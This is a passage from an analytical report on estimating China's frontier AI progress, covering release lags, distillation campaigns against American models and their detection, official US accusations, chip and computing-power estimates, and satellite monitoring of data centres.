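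The delays can also change. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it may hold models back even when that is costly. If the average American delay rose from three months to five, the measured lag would shrink by two months without any Chinese progress, and many people would conclude that China was catching up. The comparison also omits any model the company never sells, such as Model 2.

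A secret Chinese project would bias the estimate the other way. If its sponsors never released the model, testers would measure only the commercial companies' lag and could miss that China was much closer, or even ahead.

### What people, intercepts and records can reveal

An employee with the right access can describe how an unreleased model performed in internal tests and whether managers intend to release it. The Axios account shows what insiders can reveal, although they were talking to a journalist. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judge that whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective and could check a wide range of claims, but they were considering international agreements with strong political support. Without such an agreement, a Chinese engineer who talks to a foreign intelligence service risks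 prison.

Informants, whether recruited or volunteers, often have limited access. Someone who prepares training data may never see the test results. An informant may also exaggerate for money or secretly work for the other side. Employees of U.S. companies can be recruited too. In 2024, the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

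Intercepting communications doesn't require a willing informant. The messages might contain test scores, training schedules or complaints about a shortage of chips. But encryption hides a lot, colleagues in the same building can discuss sensitive work in person, and employees may exaggerate their results to managers, as informants may to spies. Analysts also need enough technical knowledge to tell a breakthrough from a routine result.

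Governments rarely explain such evidence in public, because doing so could expose the source. In July, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the government had information that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. He also claimed that Moonshot had built an internal platform for switching between access routes and had obtained restricted Nvidia chips (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). Details like these could come from an informant, an intercept or an American company's records. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't judge how reliable the claims are.

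Anyone can read published papers and patents, which reveal a laboratory's methods and who works there. But patent applications usually stay secret for 18 months, and companies can stop publishing when the work becomes sensitive. An unexplained silence can also be a clue. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb. Results can also reveal a model that nobody outside the laboratory can use, as the Riemann proof did, although companies have more reason to publicise a theorem than a new way to hack a bank.

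Companies sometimes admit things in filings and reports that they would not otherwise disclose. Any foreign government could learn about Model 2 from Anthropic's August report, though it covered events only up to 15 July. Anthropic's October warning to prospective investors was also public. The Chinese developer Z.ai is publicly traded, so it must publish accounts. Accounts can show spending and revenue but seldom what a model can do. According to Interconnects, benchmark results directly affect Z.ai's share price, which gives the company a financial reason to look strong.

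Hiring and purchases can reveal what a developer plans to build. If a laboratory advertises for experts in industrial control systems, or hires several, its next model may be better at attacking or defending power stations. But a single advertisement may be for work on an ordinary product. Purchases of training data may be more informative. Interconnects describes American data companies selling Chinese laboratories the simulated tasks on which models practise. An order for thousands of hacking tasks would reveal a lot about a future model, and the American seller would know about it. A buyer that wanted secrecy could order through another company or make the tasks itself.

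### Detecting distillation in usage records

American developers can also draw on their own records of who uses their models. These records matter because Chinese developers have used American models for distillation, a widespread and often legitimate technique. Toner (2026) told the Senate that Google researchers developed the original form in 2015 for image and speech recognition, and that developers now commonly use it to create synthetic training data. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes three more uses of a stronger model: extracting its step-by-step reasoning, cleaning data and grading a weaker model's answers during training.

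Detecting a distillation campaign starts with noticing repetition. One request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks innocent, but tens of thousands of variations on it, sent from hundreds of accounts and aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that someone is building a training set. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) explains how the company then connects the accounts, for example through shared payment methods, synchronised timing and internet addresses. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists other signs, including round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost at once.

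Connecting the accounts to a company often requires public records as well. Anthropic matched data attached to Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of its senior staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with MiniMax's published product plans. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. In February 2026, Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the three companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

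The MiniMax records gave Anthropic something close to a direct view of an unreleased foreign model. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and could see that the requests concentrated on coding and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Few intelligence services could expect to learn a competitor's priorities so quickly. But the records belong to American companies, so the German or Indian government would have to ask for them.

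Intermediaries make the records much less complete. A developer can reach Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, which promises its customers not to share their prompts with the model's maker. Resellers known as transfer stations offer access from China, where Anthropic doesn't sell Claude. They hide the user's identity and mix distillation requests with ordinary ones. CNAS found one Claude reseller with over 50,000 transactions. The companies can still read the prompts that reach their own systems, but each may see only part of a campaign spread across several providers.

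So the detected campaigns are a minimum, and some innocent users will look suspicious, such as a Chinese start-up that buys Claude from a reseller for everyday programming. The records also show what a company asked for and received, but not how much its model improved. A covert project that never queried an American model would leave no such records, and its sponsors would have good reason to forbid those queries.

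Blocking a distiller loses intelligence, because the company can no longer see what the distiller is doing. American agencies have recommended quietly giving suspected distillers worse answers or moving them to weaker models, which may let the company keep seeing some of their activity.

### The accusations of September and November

On 8 September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI published the most detailed official accusation so far, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The NSA collects signals intelligence, CISA is the US civilian cyber-defence agency and the FBI handles domestic counterintelligence. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".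 They also called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy rather than a supplement.

The agencies inferred this central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which are weak evidence of how much the models depend on distillation. Answers from an American model are cheap compared with a large training run, so buying millions of them could be worthwhile even if they helped only a little.

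The published quantities also vary a lot by company. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, estimated that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. CNAS says that even a third of that would be orders of magnitude more than the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimated for the part of R1's training in which the model learned to imitate good answers. A third is 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as many. But DeepSeek accounted for only 150,000 of the exchanges. At the same average length, that is about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, fewer than in the R1 dataset. Anthropic's numbers therefore support the case against MiniMax much better than the case against DeepSeek, though DeepSeek may have taken far more from other American companies.

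Some dates in the advisory are also puzzling. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, seven months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models, but they didn't say so.

Timing is also the main objection to the claim about Kimi K3 that the agencies repeated. NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* quotes a pseudonymous commentator who said that Moonshot was already evaluating K3 internally in April or May, before Fable 5 had been available long enough. In support of the claim, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели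 Kimi K3*. This suggests that K3's training data included Claude's outputs, but it doesn't show which version of Claude they came from, or whether Moonshot extracted them itself or collected them from public websites. In *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) reports that researchers pointed to the lack of evidence and to the model's own technical innovations.

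In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. One of its five findings is that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the training data. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the committees support the claim about training data with a Forbes estimate of about $500 million a year in data sales.

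The committees cite the September advisory for the extraction, so their report adds less evidence than it might seem to. The advisory may in turn rely partly on the companies' records. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent chance that Chinese progress depends mainly on distillation, and each new piece of evidence triples the odds. Three independent pieces would raise the chance to 87 per cent, but three that repeat the same records count as one and would raise it only to 43 per cent. The committees also had classified briefings, which might contain independent evidence, but the public can't check.

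The committees also say that China can no longer be assumed to be six months behind in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's finding in September that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. That is faster than the 6 to 18 months that Anthropic's Logan Graham predicted in April for other companies to release comparable models, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). But five months is only one month less than six, and it lies within UK AISI's range of 4 to 7. American developers had also built stronger models by September.

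China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and said that Washington was using distillation as a pretext for an industrial monopoly, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published by the state-run Global Times, that the ministry also threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The ministry defended distillation as a neutral method that developers around the world use, including American ones, but this defense would matter only if the companies had distilled American models. The companies have said very little: Moonshot declined to comment, and none of the six immediately answered questions from Bloomberg, according to Shepard (2026), in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models,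 says US*.

Public evidence makes it very likely that several Chinese companies distilled American models on a large scale. It is much less certain how much this improved their own models.

### If the ability was copied

Whether a Chinese model gained its skills through distillation matters little for assessing the threat it poses today. A hospital faces the same attack wherever the attacker's model learned to hack. Distillation matters much more for predicting what happens next.

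Analysts can't tell from a developer's lag alone whether it could keep improving without American models. Two Chinese developers could both be six months behind, with one depending entirely on the outputs of American models and the other using its own methods. If American companies stopped releasing better models for a year, the first developer would get close to the best available model and then slow down sharply, while the second would keep improving and could take the lead.

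A developer that depends on copying American models is unlikely to cross a capability threshold first. An American company could also delay that developer by keeping a dangerous model internal, but this would do little to slow an independent developer. The case for or against an American slowdown therefore depends partly on which kind of developer China has. Kratsios has argued that abilities gained through distillation may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting and stopping it.

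Measuring how much distillation helps a Chinese model is difficult. The ideal experiment would train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS points out that analysts have neither the base model nor the two datasets, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In smaller experiments, Epoch AI found that distillation meaningfully improved performance on particular benchmarks, but the effect may be different for a frontier model.

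The pattern of test scores doesn't settle the matter. Chinese models' weakness on abstract puzzles would make sense if coding and science are easier to distil, but also if Chinese companies spend their limited computing power on skills that customers pay for.

Interconnects argues that distillation isn't the major factor. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and attributes the improvement to a larger and more varied set of practice tasks and more computing power. A company can't obtain the infrastructure for that kind of training by asking Claude questions, but it can use Claude to write the tasks and grade the answers. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude as a grader. The most likely explanation is that the ability is partly copied and partly developed independently, in unknown proportions.

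Anthropic argues that people who overlook distillation wrongly treat Chinese progress as proof that export controls have failed. That may be right, but Anthropic supports the controls and competes with the companies it accuses, so its records deserve more weight than its conclusions about policy.

### Who does this work

The American government has divided the work of assessing foreign AI among several bodies. Under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the intelligence agencies, the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office are to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier projects that could affect national security. The defence authorisation act for 2026 also required the Pentagon to create an AI futures steering committee, whose tasks include assessing rivals' progress in advanced AI.

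The agencies' public judgements are less specific than these instructions. In their annual threat assessment of March 2025, they judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. The American drafting standard defines "almost certainly" as a probability of 95 to 99 per cent. But the judgement is about what the Chinese government wants, and it could be correct whether China is three months or three years behind the United States.

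CNAS argues that companies have a detailed view that the government lacks, but often can't tell who is behind an account. It recommends that the NSA tell them which organisations and networks are behind suspicious accounts, and that the Justice Department clarify when competitors may share warning signs without breaking competition or privacy law.

Other countries' intelligence services publish even less about foreign frontier models. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has published assessments of how AI will affect cyberattacks. In May 2025, it judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027. In September 2026, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level, which covers attacks of roughly that kind.

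## Chip counts and foreign computing power

A covert project that keeps its staff quiet and never queries an American model still needs chips. The few companies that make advanced ones report their revenue to investors, so analysts can estimate how many chips a country has without access to any of its laboratories:

usable computing power = legal imports + smuggled chips + domestic production + capacity rented abroad − chips that are broken or idle.

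Because chips differ greatly in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022. To convert another chip, analysts usually divide its peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Nvidia's newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, and its older A100 as about a third of one.

### China's total

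The fullest public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which the newsletter published in April 2026. All its figures are in H100-equivalents:

| Source of computing power | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
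| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The ends of the total range are almost exactly the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. For the true total to be near either end, all four estimates would have to be badly wrong in the same direction. If their errors were independent, the 90 per cent range for the total would be closer to 2.2–4 million.

In a second article under the same title, ChinaTalk estimated how many chips China would need for the AI services it runs and the models it trains, and again got 2.8 million. The writer admits that this method involves more guesswork, so the close match is partly luck and doesn't narrow the range much.

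By October, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's total at 4.6 million and expected 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. About 1 million of the 4.6 million was rented. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that the institute attributes another fifth, or about 0.9 million, to smuggling. That leaves about 2.7 million for legal imports and domestic production, which is plausible. ChinaTalk's April figures for those two sources add up to 1.4 million, and Huawei may make another 0.9 million in 2026. Newly licensed imports and smaller Chinese chipmakers would have to supply the remaining 0.4 million or so.

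Chinese figures are often in exaflops (one exaflop is 10^18 operations a second). Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* gives an industry projection of 2,576.5 exaflops for 2026. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice as many in 8-bit. The projection could therefore mean 2.6 million H100-equivalents or 1.3 million, depending on whether the forecasters assumed 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic.

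### Legal imports

Legal imports are the easiest to estimate because Nvidia publishes accounts and designed weaker chips for China after the first American export controls in 2022. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of one such chip, the H20, before Washington restricted it in April 2025. These add only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. But that figure understates what the H20s can do, because they move data to and from memory quickly. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for serving users.

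In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider sales of the H200 case by case. The H200 is about as fast at arithmetic as the H100. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from this generation in the quarter to 25 October. It then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

Many H200s may not have reached their users. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter mainland China, where Beijing restricts them to help domestic chipmakers. This figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy only 80,000, so unless the figure is wrong, most of the chips must come from other quarters or from stock that Chinese customers haven't paid for.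 If it is right, and the Institute for Progress left these chips out of its total, Beijing could raise China's computing power by 13 per cent by letting them in.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI began with the chips that prosecutors and journalists had described as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of that total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of hardware, and Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported.

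Epoch AI then discounted the doubtful allegations and divided by the share of smuggling that investigators detect. Nobody knows that share, so Epoch AI assumed a median of 25 per cent and a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate depends heavily on this guess. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really reached China, a detection rate of 25 per cent implies a total of 600,000, while 10 per cent implies 1.5 million and 80 per cent implies fewer than 200,000.

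Epoch AI also multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by their likely sales. This gave a median of 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the allegations. The two methods share some evidence, since the same chips can appear in both an indictment and a reporter's account of the Chinese market.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the difference, although customs errors could also contribute. Shipping documents alone provide very little evidence. C4ADS, an American nonprofit, counted only shipments whose records named the chips and found $13.4 million worth on routes through Southeast Asia and India, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth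 of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

### Domestic production and the memory limit

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's largest AI chipmaker, made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million that Nvidia will ship.

Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI worked out the production estimate from the memory Huawei could obtain:

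| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese-made | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

A third of the year's chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out in 2026. Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. China's leading memory maker, CXMT, has begun producing HBM3, a more advanced generation, but only a fifth of its output is usable, Hindustan Times reports.

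The Institute for Progress has a lower estimate of Huawei's production than Epoch AI. Its estimate for 2026, cited in Feith, published by the Hudson Institute, is 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents (the B300 is another recent Nvidia chip). If a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, like the B200, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's number. Huawei is far behind Nvidia in both estimates, but the difference between them is larger than most estimates of a year's chip smuggling.

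The Swiss bank UBS expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025. This is consistent with the low production estimates, because the domestic share also rises when imports stop.

### Rented capacity and idle chips

Rented capacity is the least certain part of an estimate of China's computing power. A Chinese developer can use chips in Malaysia without importing any, and the American cloud companies that ChinaTalk asked wouldn't disclose how much of their capacity serves Chinese firms. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* calculates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 through 2025 were available to rent. That figure is a very loose upper bound on what Chinese firms rent, since most of those chips have other customers.

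Distance probably doesn't prevent Chinese companies from training large models on rented chips. Chips working on the same model need fast connections to each other, but the engineers can be thousands of kilometres away. Moonshot, for example, trains its models on rented chips and prefers overseas providers. In April, ChinaTalk thought distance would probably be a barrier, but by November its *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that rented clusters made up a fifth of China's computing power and a third of what it could use to train frontier models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

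On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced restrictions on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips. An overseas data centre now needs an American licence to obtain such chips if it will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). This measure is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Some operators that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*.

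Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected the rented share to rise from a quarter at the end of 2026 to a third at the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Whether that happens now depends on enforcement, which ChinaTalk considers uncertain. The rule may improve the estimates because it requires data centres to find out who owns their customers. But it may also lead Chinese companies to rent through middlemen, which would make their use harder to count.

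Broken, idle and underperforming chips get the least attention in estimates of China's computing power. ChinaTalk deducts nothing for chips that have burnt out. Smuggled chips may sit idle because Nvidia won't service them, and Huawei's chips may perform below their specifications because the software is immature. If a tenth of China's 4.6 million H100-equivalents were broken or idle, the loss would equal all the legal imports in ChinaTalk's count.

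### Produced chips and traced chips

Analysts can start with every chip ever made and see how many they can trace, instead of building up one country's total. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, did this using Epoch AI's data. Of 20.2 million units produced by the end of 2025, 15.7 million had a known owner. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million were attributed to China as a whole and 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

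The figures of 1.12 million "chips" for China and 20.2 million for the world are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or 25 per cent of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The same data give China just over 5 per cent of the world's computing power, which matches 1.12 million out of 20.2 million. The missing million H100-equivalents could therefore be 400,000 B200s or about three million A100s.

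Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. It is probably far too high for a cluster built from untraced chips, because those chips are likely spread among many owners. Gathering them all would create a site nearly as large as the biggest known AI data centre, and it would need a similarly large electricity supply. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding even 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, though they can't rule it out.

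But a government could also build a hidden cluster from chips that analysts have already traced. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is or how it is being used, and Epoch AI had located the facilities holding only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million. The Chinese government could take 100,000 H100-equivalents from a well-known company, only 9 per cent of the 1.12 million attributed to China.

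The missing million is also a small difference between two large estimates, so if the production figure were 5 per cent too low, another million would be missing. The data stop at the end of 2025, before a year in which Nvidia is expected to add 23 million H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72 per cent of the computing power sold since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. An analyst in Berlin or New Delhi can learn a lot about the American chips from public accounts, because five large American companies own over 70 per cent of the world's supply. But Anthropic and OpenAI rent almost all their chips from such companies, so ownership records don't show how many either developer uses.

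### From chips to a training run

The number of operations in a training run is

operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds.

For 100,000 H100-equivalents, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40 per cent of peak speed for 90 days (7.8 million seconds), this gives

10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^26 operations.

Training in 8-bit arithmetic could double the result, and a project with half the chips could do the same work in 180 days.

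The leading American companies don't publish this number for their newest models, but the capacity of the largest data centres gives an idea of what is possible. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 must therefore have almost 1.2 million.

| Run | Operations |
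|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023), public estimate | 2 × 10^25 |
| All of Horinger for 90 days, at 25% of peak speed | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| 100,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days, at 40% | 3 × 10^26 |
| xAI's Grok 4 (2025), public estimate | 5 × 10^26 |
| All of Colossus 2 for 90 days, at 40% | 3.6 × 10^27 |

The lower rate for Horinger is a guess that allows for Huawei's less mature software. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could train a model between GPT-4 and Grok 4 in scale, using about a twelfth of the operations that Colossus 2 could perform in the same time.

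How useful chip counts are therefore depends on how many operations it takes to train a dangerous model. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed international agreements that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A run of 10^27 operations in 90 days takes about 320,000 H100-equivalents, which would be a noticeable part of China's total. A run of 10^24 in the same time takes about 320, and no national chip count is accurate enough to show whether that many are missing.

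### From computing power to capability

Qian writes that a common American error about Chinese AI is mistaking resources for useful capabilities. This is an error partly because algorithms keep improving. If efficiency triples every year, as in Anthropic's illustration, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train now will take about 33,000 in a year and 11,000 in two. A country with a fixed number of chips can therefore keep reaching new levels of ability, though later than countries with more chips.

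In the same illustration, the effective scale of training grows 9-fold a year, so a developer with a given fraction of the leader's computing power trails by

lag in months = 12 × ln(leader's computing power / follower's) / ln 9.

According to the Institute for Progress, the United States has about 16 times as much computing power for training as China, which would mean a lag of 15 months. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports a lag of 13 months by the institute's own calculation and an estimated actual lag of about 6.5 months. A 6.5-month lag would correspond to only a 3.3-fold difference in computing power, so something else must account for the remaining factor of five.

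The institute credits distillation with closing about half the gap in months. But subtracting one lag from the other doesn't show what caused the difference, and part of it may come from how analysts measured the two lags. If American companies hold their models back three months longer than Chinese companies do, the true lag is 9.5 months, which corresponds to a 5.7-fold difference. The 16-fold ratio is also higher than some other estimates. Epoch AI's customs-based shares imply a ratio of about 7-fold for all AI chips, which corresponds to a lag of 11 months. If the ratio is 7-fold and the lag is 9.5 months, Chinese developers are doing only slightly better than their chips would predict.

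Developers are also using more of their computing power for training after pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. In the later stage, the model practises tasks and learns from the results. Much of this work is generating answers, which developers can divide among separate groups of chips more easily than pretraining. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3 this way without a new base model. An analyst watching only for one enormous pretraining run would have missed that improvement. The strictest of the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten list covers later training with a separate limit of 10^23 operations, a tenth of its limit for a whole run.

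A national total doesn't show how companies divide their chips between research, training and serving users. Suppose two countries each have a million H100-equivalents, and one uses 80 per cent of them to serve customers while the other uses 20 per cent. The second has four times as many chips left for research and training. American companies have many more customers to serve. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that ChatGPT has more than twice as many users in a week as ByteDance's chatbot has in a month. But a government that considered a project urgent could move chips from serving customers to training within days, so the present division is a poor guide to what it could do in a crisis.

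Even the hardware measure becomes less reliable as AI systems do more long tasks. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The two differ because running agents also depends on memory and the connections between chips. Huawei's output from Chinese high-bandwidth memory would be about 3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028 when measured by memory bandwidth, but 1 per cent when measured by arithmetic.

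### Do chips hold Chinese developers back?

The best evidence that losing overseas computing power would slow Chinese AI companies comes from the companies themselves. An anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and that capacity in China couldn't make up the shortfall. The source might want to influence how the rule is enforced. But Tencent's president, Martin Lau, also told financial analysts that training of the company's models would slow down, and a listed company has little reason to invent bad news for its investors.

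Chinese chips have so far been a poor substitute for Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled. This is hard to reconcile with the report that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei chips, unless DeepSeek used both kinds or changed suppliers for later versions.

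However, Chinese laboratories have repeatedly done more with their chips than outsiders expected. R1 was the best-known case. More recently, the delivery company Meituan said that it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. If the accelerators were Huawei's 910C chips, they would amount to about 38,000 H100-equivalents. At 30 per cent of peak speed, they could perform about 9 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. That is well short of a 2026 frontier run but over four times the estimate for GPT-4, so the claim is at least arithmetically possible. In November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models with two to three trillion.

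Efficient methods don't necessarily give Chinese companies a lasting advantage. When Chinese companies publish their methods, American companies can use them too, with many more chips. This makes a developer with few chips less likely to cross a capability threshold first, but not much less likely to cross it later, because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year. Export controls can therefore lengthen China's lag without keeping it below the threshold for long.

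The new rental rule will provide some evidence in 2027. On its usual schedule, Moonshot would release Kimi K4 in January, but a person familiar with its operations expects it around the middle of the year. A strong model in January would suggest that chips matter less than the company fears, or that the Commerce Department isn't enforcing the rule. A long delay would also be hard to interpret, because American companies have tightened their defences against distillation at the same time. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects those defences to affect intermediate releases first, and the loss of rented chips to affect the large pretraining runs behind flagship models. Analysts may be able to separate the two effects by watching which kind of release is delayed.

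## Satellite images, heat and electricity

Chip counts give a national total but don't show where the chips are. A large cluster needs a building, electricity and cooling equipment, and much of this infrastructure is outdoors. Governments can photograph it from space without the host country's consent. They call this kind of collection and signals interception "national technical means". Commercial satellites now let people outside government get similar images.

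### Finding a site

The search for AI data centres usually starts with text. Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of these sites, takes leads from company announcements, local news, social media and permits, then checks them against images. Its *Methodology* gives the example of Madison County, Mississippi, where researchers had read that Amazon was building. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and recognised the new buildings by their resemblance to an Amazon data centre in Indiana.

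From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse, but it has cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators beside the building, and a substation nearby. In China, the substation is often inside a plain rectangular building, though cables still come out of it. A large building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

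Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, at 10 metres per pixel, are sharp enough to show land clearing and new buildings. Counting cooling fans requires about 30 centimetres per pixel, and recent images at that resolution cost hundreds to several thousand dollars each. A government without its own spy satellites can therefore afford this kind of monitoring.

Construction follows a predictable order: clearing, foundations, steel frame, roof, cladding, then cooling and electrical equipment. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. At Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, the first building opened 20 months after clearing began. An analyst who notices the clearing may therefore get more than a year's warning of new computing power. The warning can be much shorter if the developer moves into an existing building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* describes how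 xAI (now SpaceXAI) converted a former Electrolux building in Memphis, Tennessee. The company had 100,000 H100-equivalents running there little more than four months after work began.

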